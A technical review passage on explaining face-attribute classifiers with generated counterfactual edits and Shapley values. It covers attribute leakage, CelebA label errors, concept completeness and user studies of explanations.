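Suppose women with heavy make-up often appear in brightly lit portraits. The attribute classifier might then rely partly on bright lighting to detect make-up, and the target classifier might give brightly lit faces a higher score for attractiveness. An edit meant to add make-up could then simply brighten the face, which would raise both scores. The explanation would attribute the higher attractiveness score to make-up, although only the lighting had changed.

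An attribute classifier that is accurate on ordinary photographs can still be wrong about edited ones. The image editor is trained to make any change that raises the classifier's output, so it tends to produce images that the classifier gets wrong. Checking the edits with the same classifier would repeat the mistake. A useful check needs people, or a network with a different design and different training data.

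### Changes that no viewer would notice

Changes too faint to see can also move a classifier's score. A 256 by 256 colour image has 196,608 input values. Suppose a classifier's log-odds are a weighted sum of these values, with weights of average size 0.001. Changing every value by one brightness level out of 255, always in the direction that raises the score, leaves the picture looking the same. But it raises the log-odds by 196,608 × 0.001 / 255 = 0.77, which takes a probability of 0.50 to 0.68.

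Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* that an adversarial image often meets two of the usual requirements for a counterfactual: the prediction changes, and the image stays close to the original. It fails only the requirement that the change be plausible and meaningful to a person.

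The shift predictor never trains on the target classifier, so it does not search for adversarial image changes that fool it. However, it trains against a similar network, and changes that fool one network often fool another. The generator may also leave faint textures in every edited face.

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, argue against using generators because, when one network explains another, it is hard to tell whether an edited image reflects the classifier, the generator's learned version of a normal image or an accident of the optimisation. When they used a generator to turn healthy-looking medical images into ones that a classifier labelled diseased, the edited images resembled one another far more than the originals did. They conclude that the generator had learned a shortcut, turning every image into much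 the same picture.

An edit can add a faint texture that changes the classifier's score but that human raters would not notice. A simple test is to blur or compress the original and edited faces slightly and score both again. If most of the difference in score disappears, it probably came from fine detail rather than the visible edit.

### Measuring the leakage

Visible side effects are easier to measure. For each edit, a program can record the average change in every attribute:

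$$L_{ij}=\mathbb E_x\bigl[g_j(x^{(i)})-g_j(x)\bigr]$$

Here x⁽ⁱ⁾ is the image x after the edit for attribute i, and g_j measures attribute j. The measurement can come from an independent classifier or human ratings. In the table, the diagonal shows how strongly each edit changed its own attribute, and the other entries show leakage. It also helps to record the average absolute change, because an edit that adds make-up to half the faces and removes it from the other half would otherwise seem to leave make-up unchanged.

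Goldwasser and Hooker define almost the same score for a single pair of images, but use it to describe what a counterfactual changed. They also apply it to images edited with InterFaceGAN, a separate method that moves latent vectors along the directions of labelled attributes. Their score could therefore measure leakage in the 2022 pipeline without modification.

A leakage table can sometimes even correct the attributions. In this invented example, each edit also changes the other attribute.

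| Edit | Change in youth | Change in make-up |
|---|---|---|
| "Young" | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Make-up | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Suppose the "young" edit raises youth by 0.8 and make-up by 0.3, while the make-up edit raises youth by 0.1 and make-up by 0.7. If the target classifier ignores youth and its score rises by 0.5 for each unit of make-up, the "young" edit receives an attribution of 0.15 and the make-up edit 0.35. We can recover the classifier's unknown responses to youth and make-up, b₁ and b₂, by solving 0.8b₁ + 0.3b₂ = 0.15 and 0.1b₁ + 0.7b₂ = 0.35. The solution is b₁ = 0 and b₂ = 0.5, which is the true rule. This works only when the effects roughly add up and the edits change only attributes on the list.

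For a Shapley calculation, each edit needs to be tested on already edited faces as well as on the original, because an edit that changes only its named attribute on the original may change others on an edited face. With five attributes, each edit occurs in 16 contexts, which makes 80 cases. The 32 images that the pipeline generates already cover all these cases, so running an independent classifier on those images would be enough.

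Human ratings have the advantage of not depending on any network. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020), a generator produces grids of synthetic faces in which chosen attributes, such as hair length and skin tone, change step by step. People rate the faces, and the researchers compare these ratings, rather than the attributes requested from the generator, with the output of two gender classifiers. If lengthening the hair also made a face look younger, ratings of age would show it.

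The number of judgements needed depends on the number of images. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) describes 10,200 synthetic faces, combined into 48,000 pairs, for which people made 555,000 judgements of attributes and identity. Having five people rate five attributes in 32 versions of one face takes 800 judgements. At that rate, 555,000 judgements would cover almost 700 faces from the 2022 pipeline, compared with the four that Lahiri and colleagues published.

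### Results on handwritten digits

Edits are easy to test on Morpho-MNIST because software can measure a digit's thickness, intensity and slant directly. Dash and colleagues requested a hundred randomly chosen values of each property and compared them with the values measured in the edited digits. On average, the measured values matched the requested ones, with some variation. This shows that an edit changes the intended attribute by the right amount, but testing for leakage also requires measuring the other attributes.

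In *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation*, Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues (2024) measured every attribute after every edit. They compared a variational autoencoder, a hierarchical autoencoder with several layers of latent variables, and a GAN, a generator trained against a second network that tries to recognise generated images. In this dataset, thickness influences intensity but not the other way round, so changing the intensity or the digit should not change the thickness. The table shows how far the thickness was from its intended value after each edit, and how often an edit to the digit produced the intended digit.

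| Generator | Thickness error after editing thickness | After editing intensity | After editing the digit | Correct digit after editing the digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.109 | 0.333 | 0.139 | 77.5% |
| Hierarchical autoencoder | 0.086 | 0.224 | 0.117 | 97.2% |
| GAN | 0.228 | 0.680 | 0.393 | 45.1% |

For all three generators, thickness was least accurate after an edit to intensity. The error was roughly twice as large as after a change of digit, although thickness should have stayed the same both times. Thick strokes and high intensity go together in the training data, so this looks like ordinary entanglement of the two attributes. Part of the error may come from the networks that measured thickness, since they were also trained on few thick, faint digits.

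Measuring the attributes still does not detect damage to the rest of the image. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) criticises earlier work for checking only thickness and intensity, which does not show whether the edit preserved the individual digit. In Morpho-MNIST, a program can produce the correct edited image and compare it with the generated one pixel by pixel. The paper recommends this comparison whenever the correct image is available, but it is never available for photographs of faces.

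A method can also have low leakage because it changes too little. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) found that DiffSCM, an earlier diffusion method, preserved the original digits best in one comparison because it often failed to make the requested change. An editor that returned every image untouched would have no leakage. Any report of leakage therefore also has to show how much the intended attribute changed.

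### Results on faces

Melistas and colleagues edited age, gender, beard and baldness in CelebA images. The next table gives F1 scores for the hierarchical autoencoder, the best of the three generators in most of these tests. The scores measure how well a classifier's predictions for the edited faces matched the intended values, with 1 as a perfect match.

| Edited attribute | Age | Gender | Beard | Baldness |
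|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.654 | 0.988 | 0.952 | 0.020 |
| Gender | 0.893 | 0.949 | 0.951 | 0.860 |
| Beard | 0.908 | 0.994 | 0.441 | 0.045 |
| Baldness | 0.899 | 0.950 | 0.916 | 0.611 |

Edits to age and beards often failed to produce the intended attribute. After a beard edit, the score was 0.441 for the beard and 0.994 for gender, so the main problem here was weak edits rather than leakage into gender. Weak edits would make an attribute's Shapley value too small.

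The very low scores for baldness are harder to interpret. Melistas and colleagues attribute them to the rarity of bald faces in the data. If 10 of 1,000 faces should be bald and a classifier flags 50, including 5 of those 10, it classifies 95% of the faces correctly, but its F1 score is only 0.17. A score of 0.020 could therefore come from widespread hair loss or from a moderate number of false alarms. The average change in the classifier's output would distinguish the two.

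These scores also differ from a leakage table because the intended values follow a causal graph, which can require baldness to change when a person is made younger. In a Shapley game where baldness is a separate player, an edit to age must leave baldness unchanged.

The hierarchical autoencoder, which performed best, at first ignored the requested attributes on CelebA, so Melistas and colleagues trained it further with feedback from classifiers. They also used classifiers to evaluate the results, so errors common to the training and evaluation classifiers may have raised its scores. They acknowledge that their measurements assume these classifiers work as intended.

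They also passed faces through each generator without requesting any change. LPIPS, which measures how different two images look and is 0 for identical images, was 0.122 for the hierarchical autoencoder, 0.276 for the GAN and 0.282 for the ordinary autoencoder. The GAN noticeably altered facial features and the background. As with the reconstructed 6 earlier, such changes can shift a classifier's score before any edit.

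The faces in these tests were only 64 by 64 pixels, and the hierarchical autoencoder did not work at 256 by 256. The figures show what kinds of error to expect, but not how much edits made with StyleGAN2 and the shift predictor change other attributes.

### Switching concepts inside a diffusion model

Oueslati and colleagues place a list of concepts, such as "smiling" and "young", inside the diffusion model that draws the image. Their method, C-VCE, works as follows:

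1. Compress the photograph into a latent image and add some noise.
2. At each denoising step, have the network estimate the probability of every concept in the noisy image.
3. Replace these estimates with the user's list, in which chosen concepts are switched on or off, and predict the noise to remove.
4. Use a classifier's gradient to find the places that most influence the chosen concept.
5. Apply the edit in those places and pull the rest towards the original.

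C-VCE and L-DVCE, an existing diffusion method, were compared on editing CelebA faces to make them smile. A separate classifier recognised the smile in 97.9% of C-VCE's images and 99.8% of L-DVCE's. C-VCE changed the pixels 31% less than L-DVCE, and a face detector no longer found a face in 2.44% of its images, compared with 3.84% for L-DVCE. A face recognition network matched 94.5% of C-VCE's images to the original person, compared with 95.1% of L-DVCE's.

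Confining an edit to certain regions of an image cannot separate attributes that share a region, such as age and make-up. C-VCE also follows the correlations in its training data by design. When used to make a face male, it kept the hair length but removed the make-up. Lahiri and colleagues treat maleness and make-up as separate players, so in their game removing the make-up would be leakage.

The researchers also tried to add beards to women, a combination that is rare in CelebA. L-DVCE succeeded in 74.8% of cases, though with visible flaws, and C-VCE in 1.3%. Oueslati and colleagues regard C-VCE's low success rate as an advantage because the model avoids implausible pictures, but it is a serious problem for a Shapley calculation.

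Suppose a classifier scores a woman's face 0.80. The two players are a beard and maleness. The table compares an editor that can draw every combination of the two with one that leaves the woman's face unchanged when the requested edit is a beard.

| | All combinations drawn | Beard on a woman suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Original face | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Beard only | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Male only | 0.60 | 0.60 |
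| Both | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Share of the beard | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| Share of maleness | −0.05 | −0.25 |

One missing picture exchanges the two shares, although their total remains correct at −0.30.

### Leaving out the target classifier or the generator

He and Gori (2026), in *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, address shared errors by producing counterfactuals without a classifier. They start with two sets of images, such as healthy brain scans and scans with tumours. A network splits each image's StyleGAN2 latent vector into a common part, for what the two sets share, and a salient part, for what is specific to one set. Swapping the salient parts of a healthy scan and a tumour scan should add or remove the tumour and leave the rest of each brain unchanged.

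To keep the parts separate, they train the network against two models that take the common part as input. One predicts which set the image belongs to, and the other predicts the salient part. If either succeeds, the common part contains information about the tumour.

The researchers then tested the separation with a simple classifier. It identified the right set 58% of the time from the common part, where guessing would give 50%, and 95% of the time from the salient part. Three earlier methods scored between 65% and 68% on the common part and between 73% and 92% on the salient part.

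Adding the second opponent raised the share of swapped images that a classifier assigned to the intended class from 63.8% to 93.9%. The final version, which has an extra step to restore fine detail, added tumours successfully in 95.3% of cases and removed them in 91.4%. It took 0.25 seconds per image, while the diffusion methods designed for counterfactuals took 16 to 294 seconds.

Since no classifier guides the edit, it cannot exploit a classifier's errors. But the salient part contains everything that distinguishes the two sets. For young and old faces, it would probably include make-up and grey hair as well as wrinkles. He and Gori acknowledge that the data do not determine a unique split without strong assumptions, so another split could fit equally well and produce different edits.

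Kelly and colleagues do the opposite, keeping the target classifier and removing the generator. For each training image that the classifier labels diseased, their program first finds a minimal set of pixels that is sufficient and necessary for that label. To explain a scan labelled healthy, it looks up the most similar diseased image and takes the values of the pixels in that image's set. It then gradually moves the values in a small rectangle of the healthy scan towards those values until the label changes, using a larger rectangle if necessary.

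The method changed the label of 85% of 560 brain scans within an LPIPS distance of 0.25, and of 67% of 277 skin lesion images within 0.48. When larger changes were allowed, a GAN and a diffusion model changed more labels on the skin images, but sometimes by replacing much of the picture.

This removes the generator's errors, and the procedure gives the same result every time. But it does not make the edits meaningful, since a small patch may change the label without looking like disease. Kelly and colleagues accept this because they want to expose such weaknesses in the classifier. Their edits also apply to regions of an image, so they cannot make a face older or more masculine.

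### Recording side effects instead of preventing them

Goldwasser and Hooker let their search change anything that raised the target score and then reported how each labelled attribute changed. They ran the search on CelebA with StyleGAN3 and small networks that predicted youth, attractiveness and gender with test accuracies of 87%, 80% and 90%. For each network, they averaged the changes over 100 faces.

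Make-up, lipstick and arched eyebrows were prominent for all three networks. The networks may rely on these attributes, or the generator may add them whenever it makes a face younger, more attractive or more feminine.

The attribute predictors are less likely than those in the 2022 pipeline to share the target classifier's errors, because they are simple logistic regressions on latent vectors, while the target networks use pixels. But the predictors and target networks all learned from CelebA labels, so they may reproduce the same labeling errors.

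### Which methods could supply every coalition

Few of these methods can both change each attribute separately and produce a usable image for every combination of changes, as a Shapley calculation requires.

| Method | Separate switches for named attributes? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Shift predictor of 2022 | Yes | Unknown leakage |
| Generators tested by Melistas and colleagues | Yes | Weak edits and small images |
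| C-VCE, by Oueslati and colleagues | Yes | Suppresses rare combinations |
| Salient swaps, by He and Gori | No | One switch between two classes |
| Pixel transfer, by Kelly and colleagues | No | Edits regions |
| Latent-space search, by Goldwasser and Hooker | No | One edited image per search |

Generators that take a list of attributes as input are the most direct option. Taylor-Melanson and colleagues use one to compute Shapley values for Morpho-MNIST. A program can set every attribute, including those a causal graph would otherwise update, and keep the latent vector fixed. But Melistas and colleagues edited only one attribute at a time in their tests on digits, so those results do not measure how well combined edits work.

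The latent-space search could also become suitable. Goldwasser and Hooker suggest restricting each step to the directions of the labelled attributes. The whole change would then be a sum of one move per attribute, and a program could leave out any of these moves:

$$z_S=z+\sum_{i\in S}c_i\,w_i$$

Here cᵢ is the distance moved along attribute i's direction. Combining five such moves in every possible way would give all 32 latent vectors, and the angles between the directions would predict how much each edit changes the other attributes. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the generator would still have to produce images with combinations of attributes that were rare in its training data.

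When the generator cannot reliably draw a combination of attributes, forcing the edit can introduce visible flaws, while suppressing it gives the coalition the wrong score. Users could instead treat two closely linked attributes, such as beard and maleness, as one player. The explanation would then no longer separate their effects, but it would not require the unreliable image.

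## Whether the annotated attributes are the ones the classifier uses

An attribute that is not on the list of annotated attributes cannot receive credit, however strongly the classifier responds to it. Lahiri and colleagues chose five of CelebA's labels as players, and their method does not check whether those five are the ones the classifier uses. Adding more CelebA labels would not cover every attribute that might matter. Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, cite earlier work that found biases related to hair length and the amount of visible hair, which CelebA does not label.

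What happens to the influence of hair length depends on the edits. If hair length stays the same in all 32 images, its influence cancels out of every difference in score and the explanation leaves it out. If the edit for maleness also shortens the hair (a case of entanglement), maleness receives the credit. When effects simply add up and no edit changes another listed attribute, the share of attribute i is

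$$\phi_i=b_i\,\Delta_i+\sum_{u}b_u\,L_{iu}$$

Here Δᵢ is the change that edit i makes to its own attribute, L_iu is the change it makes to an unlisted property u, and each b is the classifier's response to one unit of change. Suppose a classifier does not use maleness, but its score rises by 0.5 for each unit of hair length. An edit for maleness that shortens the hair by 0.8 units gives maleness a share of −0.40, while an edit that preserves the hair gives it 0. The leakage table described earlier would not show this difference, because it has columns only for labelled attributes. The "unlabelled" player of de Mijolla and colleagues would receive the credit for hair length only if the edits did not change the hair.

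### Annotating the same attribute twice

Adding attributes to the list also changes the shares of those already on it, as in the earlier lipstick example. Suppose a score rises from 0 to 1 only if both A and B change. Whichever changes second raises the score, and each is second in half of the possible orders, so each receives 1/2. Now suppose the annotators recorded A twice, as A₁ and A₂, and the score rises once B and either version of A have changed.

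| Order of the edits | Edit that raises the score |
|---|---|
| A₁, A₂, B | B |
| A₂, A₁, B | B |
| A₁, B, A₂ | B |
| A₂, B, A₁ | B |
| B, A₁, A₂ | A₁ |
| B, A₂, A₁ | A₂ |

B now receives 2/3 and the two versions of A receive 1/6 each, although the classifier is the same. The combined share of the versions of A falls from 1/2 to 1/3. With k versions of A, B gets the credit in every ordering except those where it comes first, so its share is k/(k + 1). With four versions, B would receive 4/5 and each version of A would receive 1/20.

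CelebA has many labels that could lead to this mistake, including five for facial hair alone. Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, calculated the correlations between its attributes over the whole dataset. The highest was 0.802, between heavy make-up and lipstick. The next highest in the same group of attributes was 0.683, between smiling and high cheekbones. Lahiri and colleagues include make-up but not lipstick, so they avoid the most obvious duplicate.

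Two edits may affect a classifier differently even when their labels are highly correlated. A more direct test would be to compare the classifier's scores after each edit alone and after both together. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) uses a method that finds its own attributes inside a network. It removed one of any two attributes that pointed in nearly the same direction, with a dot product above 0.95, which reduced the list from 70 to 53. That cut-off is a choice, and a different one could change the shares.

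### How much of the decision a list covers

Yeh and colleagues also propose a way to measure coverage. They use the word "concept" for a property that people can recognise, and define the completeness of a set of concepts as

$$\eta=\frac{\text{best accuracy from the concepts alone}-a_r}{\text{accuracy of the full classifier}-a_r}$$

where a_r is the accuracy of random guessing. A score of 0 means that the concepts are no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means that they predict the correct labels as well as the full classifier does.

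Omitting one concept from an explanation can reduce its completeness to zero. In an example by Yeh and colleagues, a classifier outputs 1 if an odd number of concepts are present, and each concept is present half the time. Someone who knows all the concepts but one can only guess the output. Whether adding another concept raises or lowers the output also depends on the omitted one. Suppose there are three concepts, the third is omitted from the explanation, and the second is absent. Adding the first then raises the output from 0 to 1 if the third is absent and lowers it from 1 to 0 if the third is present.

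Park and He trained XGBoost, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict CelebA's "attractive" label from the dataset's other 39 labels. It was right for 79% of 40,520 images, and the image classifier of de Mijolla and colleagues was right for 78.7% of its test images. The 39 labels therefore seem to carry about as much information about attractiveness as that classifier extracted from the pixels.

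However, two models with equal accuracy can make different decisions. If each is wrong on 21% of faces, but on different faces, they agree on only 58%. The completeness score has the same weakness because it counts correct labels, not agreement with the classifier. To check the five attributes of the 2022 pipeline, researchers could generate a few thousand faces and try to predict the target classifier's scores from the attribute classifier's outputs. This requires no image edits. A poor fit would show that the list is too short or that the attribute classifier measures the attributes badly. Even with a good fit, the target classifier could be relying on something that merely correlates with the listed attributes.

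Serianni and colleagues suggest that an unlabelled property may link blond hair to maleness. They trained networks to predict CelebA's attributes and compared the image regions the networks used for each attribute with those used for maleness. Blond hair and wavy hair have similar correlations with maleness, but the regions for blond hair overlapped more with those for maleness. The researchers then retrained the networks on selections of images in which these correlations were stronger or weaker. The overlap changed with the correlation for wavy hair (a rank correlation of 0.785) but not for blond hair (0.007).

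The evidence is indirect because the measure records which parts of an image a network uses, not which features it detects there. Eyeglasses also overlapped strongly with maleness, but apparently only because both involve the area around the eyes. When every training image contained glasses, the networks for maleness relied mainly on the mouth instead. Still, blond hair is one of the five players in the 2022 pipeline. If it tends to occur with an unlabelled attribute, the attribute classifier may have learned both, and an edit for blond hair may change both.

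### Errors in the labels

CelebA's creators say only that a professional labelling company assigned the attributes. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022) checked the labels in three ways. Two annotators independently labelled 1,000 images. The researchers then looked for contradictory labels in 5,068 pairs of images that show the same photograph. They also audited the 12 attributes on which the annotators had agreed at least 95% of the time. The table gives the results for "attractive" and the five players of the 2022 pipeline.

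| Attribute | Disagreements in 1,000 images | Contradictions in 5,068 pairs | Errors among "yes" labels | Errors among "no" labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | 377 | 482 | not audited | not audited |
| Heavy make-up | 181 | 249 | not audited | not audited |
| Young | 169 | 190 | not audited | not audited |
| Blond hair | 101 | 112 | not audited | not audited |
| Male | 23 | 12 | 4.2% | 0.2% |
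| Bald | 18 | 25 | 43.4% | 0.4% |

In the audit, 43.4% of the faces that CelebA labels as bald were not bald, although the label looks reliable in the first two columns. Raw agreement is misleading for rare attributes. Only about 3% of the faces in the duplicate pairs have the label, or 30 in 1,000, so 18 disagreements are a lot. Wu and colleagues suspect that the definition of baldness is ambiguous. The attribute classifier learned from these labels and may count a high forehead or very short hair as baldness. This matters because baldness has the largest share in three of the four published pairs.

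Attributes that sound objective can still have inaccurate labels. *Can Vision-Language Models Replace Human Annotators* (2024) classes baldness and maleness as objective, youth and blond hair as semi-subjective, and heavy make-up and attractiveness as subjective. *MAAD-Face* (2020) reports that 85% of the labels were correct in a human check of all 40 attributes, but treats its figures as rough indicators.

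Even the label "mouth slightly open", which de Mijolla and colleagues used as a test case with an obvious answer, can be wrong. Wu and colleagues found that 20.9% of its "no" labels were wrong, compared with 1.6% of its "yes" labels. After they corrected the dataset, the proportion of mouths labeled open rose from 48.3% to 63.4%. Four networks trained on the original labels were about 94% accurate on the original test labels but only 85% to 86% accurate on the corrected ones. Networks trained and tested on corrected labels reached 95%.

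According to *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), these errors correlate with smiling, blurriness and high cheekbones. A network can therefore match the faulty labels better by taking smiles into account. An explanation that gives smiling some of the credit would then look wrong to a reader but correctly describe the classifier.

Attractiveness poses a different problem, because there is no correct label for an audit to recover. The two annotators disagreed on 37.7% of the images, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. Park and He therefore treat the label as a record of someone's judgement and ask how that judgement differs between images of women and men, as labelled in CelebA. They sorted the other attributes into seven clusters and assigned each image to the cluster it matched best. One large cluster includes youth, make-up and jewellery, and another includes baldness, grey hair, facial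 hair and double chins. The table gives their estimates of the probability that a face in each cluster is labelled "attractive".

| Cluster | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Youth, make-up and jewellery | 0.747 | 0.284 |
| Baldness, grey hair and facial hair | 0.059 | 0.099 |

The odds of being called attractive are 98% lower in the second cluster than in the first for women, and 72% lower for men. This fits one explanation of why the sign of maleness changed between the published pairs, which is that baldness may lower the score more for a face that looks female. The support is weak because the second cluster combines 14 attributes and contains few women, and because the figures describe CelebA's labels, not the classifier of Lahiri and colleagues.

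### The dataset behind the concepts

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how much an explanation depends on the images that supply its concepts. They explained a network that recognises 365 kinds of scene, using concepts from two labelled collections, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). They fitted a linear model to predict the network's output from the labelled concepts. For a hockey arena, the most important concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard when using ADE20k, but plaything and road when using Pascal.

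Two other methods were just as sensitive. One labels each neuron with the concept it responds to most, and it gave 60 of 123 neurons very different labels with the two collections. The other, TCAV, finds a direction inside the network for each concept. For 32 concepts that occur in both collections, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.08, where 1 would mean the same direction. Missing labels can't explain this result. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect differences in the images' content, since dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's.

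One recommendation is to take concepts from images similar to those the network trained on. Lahiri and colleagues do this by using CelebA for both the target classifier and the attribute classifier. As a result, the two classifiers may share errors, and the meaning of the attributes depends on the dataset, so "young" in the explanation means young by the standards of CelebA's annotators.

The second test measured how easily a network can learn each concept. If a network recognises bathrooms by their toilets, it should be able to recognise toilets at least as well as bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues used normalised average precision, which is high when a model ranks images with the concept ahead of images without it, and adjusts for rarity. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. For a collection of bird photographs, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the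 species. The five main concepts in the explanation for "bathroom" were all harder to learn than "bathroom". Toilet, for example, scored 39.9%, compared with 43.3% for bathroom.

A network that cannot learn a concept well probably does not base its decisions on it, so this result casts doubt on many explanations. It casts less doubt on explanations of attractiveness, because Goldwasser and Hooker's networks predicted youth and gender more accurately than attractiveness. Baldness needs a separate check, since a model that never predicts it would be about 97% accurate.

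### Concepts found inside the network

Researchers can search the network itself for concepts instead of choosing labels in advance. Yeh and colleagues look for directions in its internal activations from which the rest of the network can still predict the correct label. They also favour directions whose closest image patches resemble one another, so that people can recognise what each direction represents. The completeness score measures how well the network can predict the label from a given set of concepts. ConceptSHAP, their adaptation of the Shapley value, uses this score as v(S) and gives each concept its share of the total.

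In a network that recognises 50 kinds of animal, one discovered concept corresponded to patches of grass, which a list of body parts would have missed. It was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. The researchers also tested the new method on artificial images whose labels depended on 5 of 15 shapes. Twenty people looked at the patches for each discovered concept and named the shape the patches shared. They identified all five relevant shapes with the new method and between 2.75 and 3.9 on average with four alternatives.

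Unlike annotated attributes, the concepts this approach finds have no names. A person must look at the patches and decide what they have in common, which may not be possible for some concepts. The method also needs access to the network's activations, and its shares describe performance over a dataset, not the score of one face. High completeness is easy to reach with enough directions, because together they can reproduce the activations exactly even if none of them means anything to a person.

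*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) treats concept-based explanation methods as autoencoders that compress the activations into concepts and then rebuild them. It establishes when the concepts' attributions add up to the network's prediction and bounds the difference when they do not. Such a bound can come from the reconstruction error. If the last layer computes a weighted sum with weights w, and the concepts fail to rebuild a part r of the activations, the attributions miss w · r, whose size is at most the length of w times the length of r. An explanation with annotated attributes has no comparable measure of what it leaves out.

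CRAFT (2023) also breaks activations down into concepts, using only non-negative amounts of each. It measures a concept's importance by how much of the variation in the output that concept accounts for. People still have to name the concepts.

Neighbor Shapley, by Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Instance-wise or Class-wise?*, can score concepts in a single image. It works as follows:

1. Divide every image of a class into segments at three levels of detail.
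2. Group the segments into 20 concepts according to the network's response to them.
3. Estimate each segment's Shapley value from coalitions of its neighbours only, meaning adjacent segments and segments of the same concept.
4. Average these values to score each concept for the whole class.

Limiting the coalitions to a sample of five neighbours makes the calculation feasible. For 20 classes of photographs, removing the five concepts the method ranked highest lowered a network's accuracy to 4.7%. Accuracy fell to 17.9% when the concepts were chosen by ACE, an earlier method that also clusters segments, to 8.4% with simple occlusion, and to 5.9% with ordinary sampling of Shapley values. Simple occlusion therefore provides most of the gain over ACE without Shapley values, and using neighbours adds only a little. The concepts are still pieces of an image, so the method cannot score age, and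 hiding segments produces the unfamiliar images discussed earlier.

### Attributes from generators and text

A generator can also be used to discover attributes. StylEx, a 2021 method, trains a StyleGAN-type generator using the target classifier, then searches for the controls that change the classifier's output most. A person must interpret the series of edited images it produces for each control. The method can find an influence that no annotator thought of, but it requires training a generator for each classifier, which Lahiri and colleagues wanted to avoid.

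In DiffEx, the diffusion method from *Explaining in Diffusion*, a vision-language model proposes a hierarchy of attributes in words, so each attribute has a name. A text-to-image model then makes the corresponding edits, and DiffEx ranks them by their effect on the classifier. But the list of attributes depends on what the vision-language model can describe, and each edit depends on how the text-to-image model renders that description.

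CounTEX, a method from 2023, represents written concepts as directions in the shared image-and-text space of the model CLIP and finds the combination of directions that would change the classifier's decision. Anyone can add a concept by typing it. But CounTEX produces no edited image, so a reader cannot see whether the direction for "older" also stands for grey hair or a different pose.

*Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (Baia and Cavallaro, 2025) draws the concepts from the image being explained and describes the counterfactual in words. Baia and Cavallaro apply the method to classifiers that predict whether a photograph is private, a question as subjective as attractiveness. They choose among possible changes based on both the result's similarity to the original image and the classifier's confidence. Concepts that vary from image to image suit explanations of individual decisions,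 but they make explanations hard to compare or average over a dataset.

A search like StylEx's could first find what changes the target classifier's score. People could then name the results and add the important ones to the list of players. They would have to remove near-duplicates, because a search may find several controls for the same property and so divide its share among them.

### Tests on people

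A complete list of attributes is of little use if readers can't work with it. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people online and gave each one of four kinds of explanation. The first three used 8, 16 and 32 concepts, and the fourth showed ten example images for each possible class. Participants in the concept groups marked which concepts were present in each of ten photographs, and the software used their answers to calculate a score for each of four classes. All participants then guessed which class the network had chosen for each photograph.

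| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Correct predictions | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

All groups did much better than random guessing, which would give 25%. For the concept groups, the researchers counted the class with the highest score as the prediction. Concepts had little or no advantage over examples. If the groups were of equal size, the difference of 4.8 percentage points between the group given 8 concepts and the group given examples has a standard error of about 7 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The researchers also used only photographs for which the concept scores gave the right answer when the concepts were marked correctly. In ordinary use, the explanations would sometimes be wrong as well.

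When asked to weigh simplicity against correctness, 82% of the participants preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% wanted 64. Five attributes are well under 32, while all 39 would exceed it. A short list is easier to use but more likely to omit something that matters, and the experiment does not show what length is best for faces.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting a classifier's output. In its experiments, participants saw five images with the classifier's predictions and then predicted its output for seven new ones. Some participants received explanations during training, and others received uninformative ones as a control. One task was to notice a bias in a classifier of wolves and huskies. Shares that credit the wrong attribute might also make people worse at predicting the classifier.

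*DEXTER* (2025) comes closer to detecting faults in face classifiers. It showed 100 online workers written reports on two versions of a classifier, one trained with gender bias and one without, to test whether the reports revealed the bias. These reports describe a classifier's general behaviour, whereas a pair of faces with five attributions describes one comparison, from which the reader has to generalise.

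None of these experiments combined an original face, an edited face and a signed share for each attribute, so they don't show whether seeing the edited face helps, whether people understand that a share is an average over many combinations of edits, or whether they notice when the list of attributes is incomplete. Researchers could test the last point by training a classifier to depend on hair length and leaving hair length off the list. If an edit for maleness also shortens the hair, participants who see only the shares will probably conclude that the classifier uses gender, while those who also see the faces might notice the shorter hair.
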